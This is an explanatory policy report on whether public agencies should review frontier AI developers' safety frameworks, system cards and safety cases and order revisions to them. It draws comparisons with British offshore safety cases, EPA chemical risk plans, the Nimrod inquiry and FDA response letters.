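# Government review and mandated revision of frontier AI developers' safety documents

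## Safety documents and the powers an agency can have over them

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They write safety documents that describe which risks they look for, what their tests found, which safeguards they added and why they consider a model safe enough to use. Oil companies, chemical manufacturers and drug makers write comparable documents about their own hazards, and in those industries a public agency reads them and can often send them back. Should a public agency also review frontier developers' documents, and should it have the power to order changes?

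"Review" can mean anything from a civil servant keeping a copy on file to a company needing an agency's agreement before it may switch a model on. The documents also differ, so a sound objection to reviewing one kind may not apply to another.

### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a company-wide document in which the developer names the dangers it tracks, sets capability thresholds for them, and commits to certain safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The twelve vary a good deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions under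 which the company would halt development in eight. Only seven state an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development. The company first classified a model as "Critical" in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the threshold for cyberattacks.

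A system card covers one model and is usually published on the day of release. In it, the developer reports what it tested, what it found and what it did about it. The developer typically claims that the model stays below a threshold in the framework or, if it doesn't, that the safeguards are good enough. A model report has much the same content, but companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. In May OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match Californian and European law. In it, the company commits to deciding at least every six months whether the model reports on its most capable models need an update.

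Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in addition to its system cards, under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The report covers all publicly deployed models and some that only Anthropic's staff use, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

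Hazard assessment is older than frontier AI safety documents and mostly happens out of public view. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the definitions that safety engineers use. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Engineers start this work early, for themselves and their managers, and keep the results in a hazard log, a running list of what the organisation still has to deal with. An entry for an AI model might record that the training data contain some biology relevant to weapons and that the developer cannot filter all of it out. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds another safeguard because some users will get round the refusals. A named person accepts the remaining risk or asks for more work. In a hazard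 assessment, the developer claims only to have identified the ways things could go wrong and how likely and how bad each of them would be.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case is an argument for a decision, based on the findings of a hazard assessment. The developer writes it before a major step, such as deploying a model, and addresses it to the board of directors or regulator that has to approve the step. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the method might be adapted from nuclear power and aviation.

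The main claim in one sketch of an AI safety case is roughly that a model available to the public through an online interface poses no unacceptable risk. A risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it has none of the abilities that experts say it would need. The evidence consists of the experts' findings, the test results, a report by outsiders who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much it might improve after release. The case covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, plus a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those limits, the developer must write a new case.

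Capability tests cannot establish a probability of one in ten million, and Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use cruder objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold. The layout lets a reviewer separately challenge whether the experts named the right abilities, whether the tests measure them, and whether the risk is acceptable if the model has none of them. The last question also distinguishes a safety case from a framework. A developer can meet every commitment in its framework and still have no safety case, because the case must also justify the framework, including why a model below the thresholds is safe enough.

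The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous will stop working as models improve. Developers will then have to argue that their controls hold, that the model is trustworthy, or that other AI systems have assessed it as safe, and the authors found no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments. They also reported that critics in older industries fear safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works. They still favoured safety cases for frontier AI because the developers are few and rich and hold most of the expertise, and because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

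Feakins and colleagues think safety cases lost something when they were adapted for AI. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Their stronger objection is that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and amount to saying that nobody found anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout the design, with testing as one step among many. This criticism seems fair, and it matters for any agency that would see only the final document.

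When Buhl and colleagues wrote, four companies had published frameworks and safety cases for AI were mostly a proposal. Safety cases have since moved closer to practice but are not fully there. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a requirement before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that these guidelines leave out internal and external deployment. In November, OpenAI described its safeguards for both in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

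### Six powers and one invented case

An agency could have the power to receive a developer's safety document, ask questions about it, publish comments on it, find it deficient and order a revision, accept or refuse it before the activity it covers starts, or restrict the activity itself.

Suppose a developer's framework defines meaningful help with a dangerous laboratory task as enabling a novice to complete it in more than 5% of attempts. The testers plan 200 attempts, but as the launch date approaches, the company stops the tests after 20, all of which have failed. The company then writes in the system card that the model gives novices no meaningful help, and does not mention that the tests ended early.

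The sentence may even be true, but 20 failures cannot establish it. If the real success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. So the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a success rate nearly three times the company's own threshold. Two hundred failures would have brought that upper limit down to about 1.5%. (Even this would hold only for the prompts and tools the testers used. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may draw out more later.)

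If the agency has only the power to **receive** documents, the developer must file the system card. The agency then has the same sentence as everyone else, with no sign that 180 attempts are missing. If the law also requires the developer to file its test records, an official might notice the omission. Filing still lets the agency compare developers and gives it a dated copy if the claim later turns out to be false. Buhl and colleagues suggested an interim filing duty, with no power to penalise or restrict, so that regulators could gain experience in reading safety cases.

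An agency with the power to request information can demand the test plan, the number of completed attempts and the reason for stopping. In this case, the agency can expose the problem with one good question. Developers need to be under a legal duty to answer truthfully, since they may ignore a voluntary request.

The power to **comment** lets the agency tell the public that the claim rests on a tenth of the planned tests. Customers and journalists may care, and the company may fix the card out of embarrassment, but it may also do nothing. Anthropic has voluntarily set up outside review at this level. Under certain conditions, it gives reviewers a nearly unredacted Risk Report and asks them to publish their criticism within 30 days. They can disagree with its reasoning and recommend further measures, but the company's leaders can proceed anyway.

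An agency can **order a revision** by issuing a deficiency finding, a formal statement that the document fails a legal standard. The developer must then correct the document and resubmit it by a deadline. Such an order is a mandated revision. It requires a standard, for instance that a developer must disclose any departure from its test plan and claim no more than its evidence supports. The standard must also settle which hazards belong in the document, and Feakins and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled this for frontier AI. In the invented case, the model stays on the market while the company complies, which it can do by running the other 180 attempts or by rewriting the sentence to say that it ran 20 and cannot rule out a success rate of 14%.

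**Accept.** Acceptance reverses the default, so a developer cannot release a model until the agency formally decides that the developer's safety case meets the legal test. The company in the example could not have launched on the basis of 20 attempts unless the agency had accepted them as enough, and each week of delay would have postponed its launch. According to Buhl and colleagues, regulators of nuclear sites, petrochemical installations and railways already work this way.

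Developers have begun to describe similar arrangements for themselves. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the safety case for a training run goes to several of the company's own senior managers, any of whom can veto the run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Anthropic goes further on paper, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal leaves open how this would be enforced and what role governments would have, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας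 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

An agency with the power to **restrict** can order the company to withdraw the model, limit it to vetted users, add a safeguard or stop training, without first finding fault in the company's safety documents. Suppose the company finishes its tests and accurately reports a success rate of 12%, which is above the threshold. An order to revise the card would achieve nothing because the card is already complete and accurate.

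The six powers are listed only roughly in order of strength. A legislature could let an agency pull a dangerous model from the market without giving it any say before release. It could also let an agency order revisions without letting it ask questions, in which case the agency's corrections would be mostly superficial.

### Correcting the document, changing the practice

An agency that orders a developer to correct a safety document needs a standard for whether the document is accurate and complete. If the agency orders the developer to make a system safer, someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is harder to write into law and harder for the agency to defend in court.

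An agency with authority only over the text of a safety document could still change what a company does. OpenAI states that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If a company with that rule has to write "we cannot rule out 14%" beside a threshold of 5%, it also has to adopt the safeguards that go with the threshold. California's law, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the promise has legal force there.

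The reach of this power depends on what the company has promised, and companies can promise less. Anthropic used to commit itself to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. A developer ordered to revise a document can also weaken its commitments, because the easiest correction is often to make a claim vaguer. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what their authors had already decided. An agency that could only send documents back might get better-written documents with the same flaw.

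Reviewing a document also differs from testing a model. A reviewer could discover the 180 missing attempts from the test plan and the logs, without access to the model. A government laboratory that ran all 180 itself without reading the system card would learn more about the model's abilities but nothing about whether the company describes its own tests honestly. Buhl and colleagues would have reviewers read the whole argument and repeat selected tests. For the invented company, reviewers would probably repeat the laboratory test, since the claim in the card depends entirely on it.

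## How regulators review oil platforms and chemical plants

In Britain, a company may not run a new offshore oil platform until a public authority has accepted its safety case. In the United States, a chemical plant can operate once its owner has filed a risk management plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may later order the owner to correct the plan. In both countries, officials read hazard documents that companies wrote about themselves, as an AI regulator would have to. The two laws differ mainly in who bears the consequences of a slow review, because a new British platform stands idle while officials read, whereas an American plant keeps running.

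### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. According to Barrell (1992), his central recommendations were that offshore companies should develop effective systems for managing safety, and that the operator or owner of each installation should write a safety case and submit it for acceptance. In April 1991, the government transferred offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety agency, which opened a new division for it.

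Operators had until 30 November 1993 to give HSE a detailed safety case for every installation off the British coast. HSE and the industry agreed on 61 "exemplars" for priority assessment, Oil & Gas Journal reported in *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. Operators would get early feedback to use in later cases, and HSE's staff would get practice assessing a range of cases. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggested that AI regulators could start by collecting safety cases and learning to read them. The North Sea operators, however, already knew they would need HSE's acceptance.

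After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico, the European Union extended the requirement for safety cases to all its offshore waters. Britain rewrote its rules to match in the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. HSE now shares the work with the government's offshore environmental regulator, because the newer rules also cover major environmental damage.

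### From submission to acceptance

The operator of a planned production platform must notify the authority early in the design and submit a safety case before the platform starts operating, as the industry association Oil & Gas UK explains in *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished. Early notice partly addresses this complaint, because officials learn of a project while its designers can still change it.

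HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives a timetable for the review. The operator uploads the safety case on day 0. A manager reads it by day 15 and can return it at once if it has little prospect of acceptance. If it looks good enough to assess, the managers tell each specialist in writing which parts to examine, and the specialists start reading on day 16. A specialist who finds a problem writes it up as an "assessment issue", and the operator must respond formally. The specialist can return the response if it is inadequate.

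For a production platform, the specialists have until day 170 to settle these issues. The managers then write a recommendation, and a separate decision-maker accepts or refuses the case between days 176 and 180. Installations that don't produce oil or gas, such as drilling rigs, get a decision by day 90. So do material changes to an existing installation and plans to dismantle one.

The deadlines are flexible. If an operator answers late or badly, the managers can propose a later decision date, which the operator has to agree to. HSE also has written procedures for differences of professional judgement and for decisions it calls "finely balanced", so assessing a safety case is evidently still not mechanical after thirty years of practice.

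After the decision, the operator adds the clarifications and corrections from the assessment to the safety case and uploads the final copy. The acceptance process therefore also gets documents corrected. HSE rarely needs to threaten operators for this to work, since an operator with an idle platform has good reason to answer HSE's questions.

Once a platform is running, an operator that wants to make a material change must submit a revised safety case and wait for acceptance before the change takes effect. The same applies to moving a production platform or dismantling a fixed one. Smaller revisions may take effect without acceptance, and the operator is the first to judge whether a change is material. A frontier developer under a similar law would have to decide whether a new version of a model was a routine update or needed a fresh decision from the regulator.

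Many small changes can also add up. HSE tells its specialists to keep to their instructions and says they need not reassess information it has already accepted. This saves a lot of time, but after ten modest revisions a platform could differ considerably from the one officials originally considered as a whole. The regulations therefore also require operators to conduct periodic "thorough reviews" of the entire safety case and send the authority a summary. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, these reviews should give the workforce and the authority some confidence that the safety case is still fundamentally sound.

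### What acceptance certifies

Australia has a similar law with shorter deadlines. Its regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), has 90 days to accept or reject a new safety case and 30 days for a revised one, according to NOPSEMA's *What is a safety case*. If it can't decide in that time, it must tell the operator and propose a timetable. The Australian Government (2024) remade the underlying regulations, which were due to expire in April 2026, adopting recommendations from a review of offshore safety.

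NOPSEMA can reject an inadequate safety case or ask the operator for more written information. NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management* warns operators that either may delay their project and advises them to submit well in advance. Because an offshore regulator can ask for more information instead of rejecting a safety case, it is hard to judge the regulator by how many cases it rejects. A strict regulator that keeps asking questions until the operator has fixed every problem might never reject one, and neither would a regulator that accepts every case. HSE's early returns complicate the count further, because a case sent back to the operator on day 10 never reaches the decision-maker.

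An accepted safety case may still contain factual errors, because NOPSEMA tells its assessors to make a "fundamental assumption" that the operator's information is correct. Suppose an operator writes that two independent pumps supply water to the platform's fire hoses. An assessor can ask whether two pumps are enough, or whether a single fire could disable both. But if the second pump has been out of order for a year, the assessor can't learn that from the document.

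For some projects NOPSEMA also requires "validation", an independent check of the engineering, and it can't accept the safety case until the validation is adequate. The operator and NOPSEMA agree beforehand on what the validation should cover, and in certain circumstances they can agree that nothing needs validating.

Acceptance therefore means that the operator's argument meets the legal test if the facts in it are true. Inspectors check later whether those facts are true and whether the crew follows the procedures in the document. This division of labour seems reasonable offshore because an inspector can fly out to the platform and ask someone to switch on the pump. It would have done little good in the invented case of the developer that stopped its tests after 20 of 200 attempts, because an assessor who assumed the system card was correct would have had no reason to ask about the other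 180.

### Ordering a chemical company to revise its plan

American plants that hold more than a certain quantity of listed toxic or flammable substances must submit a risk management plan to the EPA. The plan describes what the plant could release, how the company prevents accidents and what it would do if one happened. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (EPA, 2026) puts the number of respondents to the agency's rules at 14,226. They include oil refineries, water-treatment works and food warehouses that use ammonia for cooling. The plants don't need the EPA's approval to operate. The agency could hardly assess 14,000 plans the way HSE assesses a platform, so it selects some of them for an audit.

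*§ 68.220 Audits*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the audit procedure. Either the EPA or a state agency that runs the programme can carry out an audit. The agency may select a plant because of its accident record or that of its industry, the type and quantity of substances it holds, its proximity to the public, or the hazards in its plan. It may also select plants at random. Plants with a high rating in a voluntary scheme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) are exempt from random audits and from audits prompted by other companies' accidents, but the agency can still select them on the other grounds.

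Auditors have a right to enter the site and see the supporting documents. They can also learn a lot by comparing plans. In older guidance, EPA gave the example of a refinery that used only a checklist to analyse the hazards of a distillation column, or failed to list the hazards expected from the chemicals in it. The agency may ask the refinery to explain and compare its plan with those of other refineries that use the same chemicals. Discrepancies can lead to a request for more information or an inspection.

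If the agency finds the plan inadequate, it can issue a preliminary determination that lists the necessary revisions, explains the reasons for them, citing industry standards where they apply, and sets a timetable. The operator has 90 days to reply in writing. The agency may set a shorter deadline if this is necessary to protect public health or the environment, or grant more time if the operator asks before the deadline.

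The operator can accept the revisions or reject some or all of them, but it must explain each rejection and may propose an alternative. The agency can then issue a final determination. It must explain why it insists on any revision the operator rejected and why any alternative it turns down is unreasonable. The public can read the preliminary determination, the operator's reply and the final determination.

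The operator breaks the rule if it hasn't revised and resubmitted the plan 30 days after "completion of the actions" in the agency's schedule. Under a literal reading, the 30 days would never begin for an operator that never completed the actions. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, takes the phrase to mean 30 days after the deadline in the schedule, which is surely the intention.

Suppose the agency issues a preliminary determination on 1 March and the operator replies on the last permitted day, 30 May. The agency issues its final determination that day and allows 60 days for the revisions, until 29 July. On the trade publication's reading, the operator would be in violation from 28 August, 180 days after the process began. HSE also has 180 days to decide on a production platform, but the chemical plant will have operated under a deficient plan throughout. The process could take much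 longer, because the regulation sets no deadline for the agency to start an audit or issue either determination.

EHS Daily Advisor also points out that when an audit finds a violation, the operator doesn't immediately receive a notice of violation. It first gets a chance to fix the problem, which gives it less reason to be defensive with the auditors. The EPA can still use its separate powers to investigate and enforce.

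The agency may use these orders only to require revisions that bring the plan into line with the rules on what a plan must contain. If the plan is complete and accurate but the plant is dangerous, the agency has to use other powers.

A power to order revisions is also of no use if the regulator never reviews the plan. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2009), the agency's internal watchdog, found that the EPA had not inspected or audited 296 of the 493 facilities it had identified as high-risk. In 2005 the agency had identified 1,516 facilities that had missed their deadline for resubmitting a plan, and by March 2008 it had not resolved the status of 452 of them. In *Improvements Needed in EPA Training and Oversight for Risk Management Program Inspections* (2013), the watchdog concluded that the agency's controls on training and quality gave only limited assurance that its inspections were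 effective.

These findings are old and the EPA may have improved since, but an agency that audits selectively can still fall behind without anyone outside it noticing. An offshore operator waiting for acceptance will notice a delay at once and complain. The risk in an acceptance regime is that an understaffed authority gives in to such complaints and reads the operator's submission too quickly.

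### The American rules in 2026

The audit procedure was in force in July 2026, and the EPA has not proposed to change it. But in February 2026 the EPA proposed a rule, covering 14 subjects, that would undo much of what it had added to the surrounding rules in 2024. The comment period had closed by August, with about 31,000 comments. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (Spencer Fane, 2026) expected a final rule towards the end of the year. The EPA estimates that the proposal would save companies more than $230 million a year.

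Some of the proposed changes would affect what an auditor can find. The 2024 rule requires companies to record why they declined a recommendation from their own hazard review, and the proposal would remove that requirement. The 2024 rule also expanded the use of outside auditors, which the EPA would now either abandon or limit to plants that have had two accidents in five years. The proposal would also delete several items from the required contents of a plan. Since auditors can only order a company to meet those requirements, their power would shrink even though the section that grants it would stay the same. An AI agency with broad power to order revisions could be limited in the same way if system cards were required to contain only a few items.

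EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) is the agency's fourth change of direction in ten years. According to the proposal, EPA issued new requirements in 2017, most of which never took effect, withdrew or weakened them in 2019, and restored many of them in 2024. Many of the 2024 requirements do not apply until May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), so they too may be withdrawn or weakened before most companies have had to comply.

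### Do safety cases and risk plans prevent accidents?

The EPA defends its proposal partly by saying that it lacks specific data to show that some of the current standards have reduced accidental releases or would do so. It also argues that the programme was working well enough before the 2024 rule, citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). That 45% fall counts against the claim that the 2024 additions were urgent, because most of them had not yet applied. But equipment, production and much else will also have changed in those nine years, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to risk management plans, let alone whether the audits helped.

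The evidence on safety cases is no better. Buhl and colleagues noted that there is little empirical research on whether they work. HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) recommended keeping the British offshore regulations, but HSE was reviewing rules that it helps to enforce. A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret. After Piper Alpha, Britain introduced safety cases, new safety management systems and a new regulator within a few years of each other, so any of them could have caused an improvement.

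Disasters are also too rare for a good record to prove much. Suppose that without safety cases an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen in British waters once every 20 years on average, and that safety cases halve the rate. The expected number of such accidents over 30 years would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none in that time would rise from about 22% (e^−1.5) to about 47% (e^−0.75). So 30 years without a disaster would be only about twice as likely if safety cases halved the rate as if they had no effect. Researchers could count smaller events such as gas leaks, which are common enough to compare, but fewer leaks need not mean fewer explosions.

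The same statistical problem would affect almost any measure against rare disasters, and none of this is evidence that safety cases fail. But it means the argument for them rests largely on engineering judgement and inquiries into particular accidents. The best-known inquiry into a bad safety case concerned a military aircraft.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod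 MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He found it full of errors and wrote that it had missed the key dangers.

The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it took four years to produce, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and consultancy fees for one part of it exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. They missed risks from later modifications, including one for in-flight refuelling, and earlier incidents that should have served as warnings.

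The Nimrod safety case may well have been worse than having none because, as Human Factors 101 points out, it gave a false sense of security and took resources away from actually managing safety. This is the most serious objection to mandatory safety documents, because companies will produce a document the law requires whether or not anybody has thought about the risk. Lord Cullen had warned of this in a later inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, when he said that safety cases should help people think about risk and were "not an end in themselves".

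But Haddon-Cave did not conclude that the Ministry should abandon safety cases. He thought a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. If he was right, the accident is evidence both that a good safety case can save lives and that experienced organisations can spend years producing a worthless one. A regulator can't order a company to have the right attitude, although attitude may determine whether building a safety case is tedious or rewarding, as Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a lecture to the nuclear industry eight years after his report.

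The usual reply to the Nimrod criticism is that competent people who are independent of the authors should review safety cases. The government moved in this direction. It accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010, as MAA (2014) recorded. (One of the four that it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases".)

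The reply is partly persuasive, because a reviewer who didn't share the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway might have asked the questions that the safety case's authors failed to ask. But the safety case already had an independent adviser, and the aircraft was still lost. An adviser can only recommend, whereas an authority whose acceptance is required can refuse to let the activity start. The Nimrod experience is therefore a reason to give reviewers that power, or at least the power to send a document back.

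Even that would not have been enough without expertise. A reviewer who assumed, as NOPSEMA does, that the operator's facts were correct would have missed many of the errors in the Nimrod safety case. But an engineer who knew how aircraft refuel in flight could have noticed from the text alone that a fire risk was missing, just as an EPA auditor can notice a hazard missing from a refinery's plan. Both can draw on long experience with similar machines. A reviewer of a frontier model would have far less to compare it with, and most of the people who know what to look for work for the developers.

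## How regulators send back drug applications and bank resolution plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs that few people have taken, so its staff, like the reviewers of a new AI model, can't rely on a long record of use. The FDA requires the company to produce the evidence, largely under the agency's own rules, and the company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. US bank regulators review a bank's plan for its own collapse, which has never happened, and the bank stays open during the review. In both fields, regulators usually respond to a bad document with a letter listing its problems.

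### From the first trial to the response letter

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first register the drug with the FDA and submit its plan for the trials. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and the larger Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA sees these trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company does, though in less detail. An FDA reviewer would probably have caught the hypothetical AI developer that stopped its tests after 20 of 200 attempts, because the developer would already have filed its plan for 200.

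After the trials, the company submits an application with its results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse to file one that isn't. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists then examine the application, question the company and inspect factories and some trial sites. They also receive data on individual patients, so they can redo the company's calculations. An Australian offshore assessor, by contrast, starts by assuming that the operator's facts are correct.

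If the FDA decides it can't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter describing the specific deficiencies, according to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters*. The letter might ask for another trial, repairs to a factory or a more cautious label. In August 2008, these letters replaced the older "approvable" and "not approvable" letters, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. After a resubmission, the FDA aims to decide within two months if the corrections are small and within six if they are substantial.

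The FDA's letter identifies deficiencies in the application but doesn't order the company to do anything. The FDA withholds approval while the deficiencies remain, and the company can't earn anything from the drug in the meantime.

### Review times and industry fees

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA for reviews, and the agency commits to target review times in return. For a new kind of drug, the FDA currently aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months after the 60-day filing period, and 90% of priority applications within six. Including the filing period, that is about twelve months for a standard review and eight for a priority review. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) gives 10 to 12 months as typical for a standard review. If the FDA misses a target, the drug still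 has to wait for approval.

In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged companies about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data, whether or not it approved the drug. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating human drugs. An AI agency could charge similar fees, but money doesn't guarantee enough reviewers. In November 2026, the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

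The FDA can review drugs much faster when its leaders want it to. In June 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, started a pilot programme to review drugs in one or two months if they served national priorities. The Reuters journalists Wingrove and Abutaleb reported in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat* that, of the 22 drugs that received a voucher for faster review, about a dozen have won approval, several at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. A council of political appointees oversaw the reviews, and critics feared it would favour companies that had met the president's demands, for example on prices. Reuters' sources said in November 2026 that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department said it was continuing. It is too early to know whether the quick reviews missed anything, because some side effects take years to appear.

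### Ordering a change to a drug's label

A drug's label tells doctors who should take the drug, at what dose and with what risks. The company drafts it and the FDA approves the wording along with the drug. Many risks are discovered only after approval, when far more people take the drug than took part in the trials.

Before 2007, if the FDA wanted a new warning on a drug's label, it had to negotiate with the manufacturer or try to remove the drug from the market. The agency and the manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx took more than a year to agree on how the label should describe the drug's risk to the heart. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency the power to order label changes.

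Under the act, the FDA first notifies the company of the new safety information. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label needs no change. If the FDA disagrees with the response, the two sides have another 30 days to discuss it, unless the agency grants more time. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply or five to appeal. Without an extension or an appeal, the process takes at most 90 days.

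Of the procedures in older industries, this is probably the closest to an order to correct a system card. The product stays on the market, the order concerns the text, and the agency needs a specific reason. It is also better designed than the EPA's procedure for chemical plants, because the law sets deadlines for both the agency and the company.

The FDA has less influence over a company once its drug is on sale, because the company is no longer waiting for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008, whose makers had promised further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%).

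### What companies said about their rejections

For many years the FDA kept complete response letters confidential, so the public usually knew only what the company chose to put in a press release. Lurie and colleagues (2015), FDA researchers who could read the letters, compared them with the press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, published in The BMJ. They covered all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 were for conventional new drugs and 13 for biologics (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*).

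The researchers split every letter and press release into separate statements and checked which ones matched. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, explained that a letter objecting to a drug's safety, effectiveness and manufacturing would contain three statements. The letters contained 687 statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them (14%). The companies disclosed 52 of the 341 objections about safety and effectiveness (15%). According to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015), 11 of the letters had no press release, and another 13 had press releases that matched nothing in the letter.

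The 14% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were. The average letter contained 11 statements, and a press release can reasonably leave out some complaints about a factory. Counting the letters that had no press release also lowers the figure, though excluding them would raise it only to about 17% if they were of average length. The more serious omissions are harder to excuse. In 32 of the letters, the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, which can take years, and only 19 of those companies said so (RAPS, 2019). Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of those companies mentioned this in its press release.

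A later study by FDA staff found even less disclosure at an earlier stage. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters in which the agency refused to begin a review. The applicants disclosed only 16 of the letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

In both studies, FDA employees judged how companies had described the FDA's own decisions, and they may have read the press releases harshly. But companies could have published the letters themselves if they thought a summary would be unfair. A frontier developer might well describe an agency's objections to its system card just as selectively. The agency will probably have to publish its own letter for customers and the public to learn what was wrong with the first version.

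### The FDA's attempt to publish its letters

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters online. All of them concerned drugs it later approved, and it had already published most of them elsewhere, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. In September the FDA also released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

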